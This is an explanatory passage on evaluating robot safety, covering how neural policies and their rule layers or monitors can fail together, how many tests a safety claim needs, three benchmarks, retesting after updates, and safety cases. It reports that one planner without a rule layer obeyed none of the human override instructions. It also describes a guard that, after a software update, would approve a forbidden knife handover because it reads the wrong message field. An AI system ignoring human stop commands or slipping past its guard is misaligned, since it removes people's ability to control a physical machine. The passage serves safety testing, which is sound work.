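Terrosi and colleagues tested the effect of training directly. They saved versions of a neural network at several stages of its training and had each one drive a simulated car on the same routes. The car's monitor used a laser distance sensor that the network didn't have, which is good practice. Further training could still make the monitor less effective, because the remaining crashes were increasingly of kinds it couldn't prevent. A round of training could even make the network safer by itself but less safe in combination with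 the monitor. This is the best direct evidence that a network and its monitor can fail in the same situations, but the network was at an early stage of training, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a VLA and a robot's rule layer.

Results from HazardArena, the set of paired safe and dangerous tasks described earlier, are more hopeful. In tests by Chen and colleagues, refusal training worked against property damage, which the outside judge tended to miss. The real arm threw away valuables in 41 of 100 trials before the training and in none afterwards. The judge also missed a quarter of the food hazards, and some of the failures that remained after refusal training in simulation involved food too. Chen and colleagues tested the judge and the training separately, so these results suggest where their failures would overlap but don't measure how much.

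### How many tests are enough

If a robot fails in a share p of tasks, the chance that it gets through n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the engineer needs enough clean tasks to make this chance 5% or less at p = 0.001:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995.

The test therefore requires about 3,000 tasks without a failure. As an approximation, n tasks without a failure show that the failure rate is below 3/n. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 4,750 tasks, and if two occur, to about 6,300.

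The test is also hard to pass. An arm with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of finishing 3,000 tasks without a failure. If the engineer retrains the policy after a failure, the count has to start again.

A failure rate of 0.1% isn't very safe. A household that gives the arm 50 tasks a day would see a failure about every 20 days. To show that the household would see less than one failure every ten years, one arm would have to work for 30 years without a failure, or 30 arms for one year.

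The same arithmetic applies to small published trials. Chen and colleagues, for example, report a 0.4% rate of dangerous completions on a real robot arm, based on 2 failures in 500 trials. The true rate under those test conditions could be as high as about 1.3%.

Measuring the overlap takes far fewer tasks. In 1,000 tasks, the safety-trained policy in the invented example makes about 20 unsafe proposals. A layer that catches 95% would stop about 19 of them, and one that catches 60% would stop about 12, a large enough difference to notice. The engineer can also stage dangerous situations more often than they occur in real kitchens, then weight the results by how common each situation is. Those weights are usually guesses, and any error in them causes an error in the final rate.

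Terrosi and colleagues warn against measuring the policy's rate of unsafe proposals and the layer's catch rate in separate tests and multiplying the two. The product is right only if the catch rate is measured on unsafe proposals from the same policy. All these calculations also assume that the test tasks resemble real use. For example, testing a robot by having it move the same pan to the same trivet 3,000 times would provide little evidence about how safely it handles knives.

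### Three benchmarks

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tests planners on 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones in a simulated home. Some hazardous tasks are direct orders, such as breaking a vase. Others are vague, or hide the danger in a long series of steps. In one of these longer tasks, the robot must turn off a stove within two steps of turning it on.

The test covered nine planner designs running on GPT-4, none of which received safety instructions. The most cautious design refused 10% of the detailed hazardous orders and 32% of the vague ones. On the long tasks, the best design finished safely 70% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on long tasks but only slightly better on the others. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

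The safe tasks make it possible to separate caution from incompetence. If a planner succeeds at a share θ of the safe tasks it accepts, and deliberately avoids a share α of the hazardous tasks it accepts, it should succeed at

θ(1 − α)

of those hazardous tasks. A planner that completes 70% of the safe tasks and 56% of the hazardous ones therefore has an α of 20%. For all nine designs, poor planning explained more failures on hazardous tasks than refusal and deliberate avoidance did. The formula assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, and Yin and colleagues kept the average number of steps nearly the same.

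They also added a GPT-4 filter that checked each step. It stopped some hazardous actions, but it rejected many safe tasks and hardly helped with long tasks.

HazardArena tests VLAs and deals with incompetence differently. It records when the robot starts a task, when it reaches a point just short of irreversible harm (which Chen and colleagues call "commit"), and when it completes the task. A robot that pushes a plug towards a socket and drops it at the last moment has committed, even though it never completes the task. In simulation, the VLA π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached the commit point in 61%. Refusal training cut these figures to 4% and 6% and left success on safe tasks at 36%.

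The ranking of two policies can depend on which event the tester counts. When the task was to insert something into a power outlet, one VLA completed the dangerous version less often than another (34% vs. 36%) but reached the commit point more often (62% vs. 46%).

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot stays under control when permissions, software or conditions change. It comes from the group that proposed moving all control over execution into a separate layer. The group ran 125 scenarios in a simulated home, covering forbidden skills, changing conditions, recovery from faults, software upgrades and human override. They compared four systems, including the same planner with and without a rule layer.

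| Measure | Planner alone | Planner with rule layer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall governance score (maximum 1) | 0.577 | 0.944 |
| Software upgrades detected | 40% | 100% |
| Human overrides obeyed | 0% | 100% |
| Tasks completed | 89.6% | 69.6% |

The planner completed 25 fewer tasks with the layer than without it, but part of this drop is correct behaviour. Twelve of those tasks were in the override scenarios, where a person told the robot to stop or changed its instructions. The planner alone completed every task in that group because it ignored the person. Anyone who measures safe success has to decide in advance whether obeying an instruction to stop counts as a failure.

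The layer was less good at continuing its work after an upgrade. It noticed every upgrade and broke no new permissions, but scored only 0.32 for adapting its plan. The recovery score measures whether the robot stayed within its permissions while recovering, so all four systems scored close to perfect even though none completed more than 48% of the recovery tasks. Qin and colleagues wrote the rules that define correct behaviour, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown a high score predicts safe use in real buildings.

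### What the benchmarks leave out

None of the three compares all four versions of a robot.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Safety training | Rule layer | Both together | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | Plans | No | Yes, a step filter | No | No |
| HazardArena | Movements | Yes | Yes, a guard | No | For training only |
| EmbodiedGovBench | Use of skills under rules | No | Yes | No | No |

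They also leave out the fast safety filter, so none of them shows whether the arm would stop for a hand. EmbodiedGovBench is designed to cover a move to a new site and teams of robots, but the experiment tested neither. ASIMOV tests judgement and planning, so it doesn't fill these gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks for robots are still concentrated in simulated households.

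Many simulations also pause while the model computes its next action. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this pause in *RT-Safe*. Eight current vision-language models steered a robot through a simulated city with pedestrians, vehicles, slippery patches and traffic lights. The models attempted the same routes twice, once with the simulation pausing for each decision and once with it running continuously.

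| Hardest setting | World pauses | World keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it with no safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 |

About 84% of the collisions in the moving world happened while the model was still deciding. Giving the models more time to reason raised the average to 62 collisions per run. The models' ranking also changed, so a developer who relies on a paused test can choose the wrong model. The instructions differed slightly between the two modes, but that can't plausibly explain a twelvefold rise.

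These robots had no fast filter to move them out of the way, but the kitchen arm would have one. The result still matters for a guard that uses a large model, because the guard's processing time adds to the planner's. A test of the planner and guard together should keep the cook moving while both run.

Tests with real hardware can include semantic hazards without endangering anyone. Chen and colleagues used a soft mannequin in place of a baby and harmless stand-ins for dangerous objects, and a person stood by with an emergency stop. The engineer could test the kitchen arm with a blunt knife, a pan of cold water and a padded dummy on a motorised rail.

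### Retesting after a change

Retraining the policy makes the layer's old catch rate unreliable, even if the layer hasn't changed. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the controller invalidates the estimate. The engineer therefore has to run the new policy with the layer off and on, and check which unsafe proposals get through. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (2026) reports that the movement patterns that warn of failure depend on the VLA's design, so a monitor that works for one kind of VLA may be nearly useless after a switch to another.

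After a software update, a guard can keep running but no longer check the right content. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) examines 18 such faults in software frameworks for language models. In a typical case, the guard reads one field of a message while the content it should check arrives in another. If an update to the kitchen arm's planner moved the recipient's name to a new field, the guard could approve handing the knife to Sam because it would no longer read the name. A simple check after each update is to send a few forbidden plans through the whole system, with the motors off, and confirm that the guard blocks them.

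Engineers should test an edited rule on both sides of its boundary. If the owner raises the clearance between a hot pan and a child from 1.0 to 1.2 m, the engineer should confirm that the arm keeps the new distance and can still reach the trivet when Sam is at the table. The policy may have learned to work within the old limit, so the filter could interrupt it far more often. Changing a whole set of rules can have large effects. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, the share of hazardous actions was 1% with hand-written rules alone and 11% with rules that software had derived from documents.

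At a new site, the robot may meet hazards that neither its training nor its enforced rules cover. Feng and colleagues cite a benchmark for scientific laboratories on which general models' safety performance fell by an average of 32% in high-risk situations, such as handling chemicals. Even a move to another home changes the lighting, the camera's view and the places where people lean. The engineer should repeat the perception tests there, update the household profile and test the most dangerous tasks with cold pans before anyone cooks.

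The engineer can run inexpensive simulated tests after every change and save the long series of clean tasks for versions that will go into homes. But results from an old version can't count towards the 3,000 tasks for a new one unless the engineer can show that the change doesn't affect those results. That might be possible for a new voice for the arm, but not for a new detector.

### A safety case for the pair

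A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for the kitchen arm would first state the use, such as one kitchen, pans up to 3 kg and no children under two in the room. It would then list the hazards and set a tolerable rate for each.

The central claim is that the trained policy and the rule layer together meet the safety target. If the target allows unsafe actions in 0.1% of tasks and the policy proposes them in 2%, the safety case has to show that the layer stops at least 95% of that policy's unsafe proposals. A catch rate measured on another policy doesn't support the claim. An overall average is weak support, because a layer could stop every small bump and miss most burns. The case should therefore give a separate catch rate for each serious hazard and state where there are too few examples to estimate one.

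It also has to explain why one fault wouldn't defeat both halves. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends openly stating such assumptions of independence and testing them with degraded information and failed handovers between components. *Physical AI* (2026) also calls for testing each safeguard alone and the system as a whole. An engineer could cover one camera, delay the hand detector by 0.1 seconds or crash the guard halfway through a task, then record which parts can still detect the danger and act. If neither half can detect hazards with one camera covered, the two are a single safeguard against any hazard that only this camera can see.

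As part of the argument, the engineer also has to show that each fallback movement works from wherever the layer interrupts the arm, even when the policy has failed.

The case should also name the changes that would invalidate it and say who checks for them. Once the arm is in use, new evidence can come from the record of safety decisions that EU law requires some machines to keep. If the filter starts correcting hot-pan movements twice as often as it did in testing, the engineer should investigate even if nobody has been burned.
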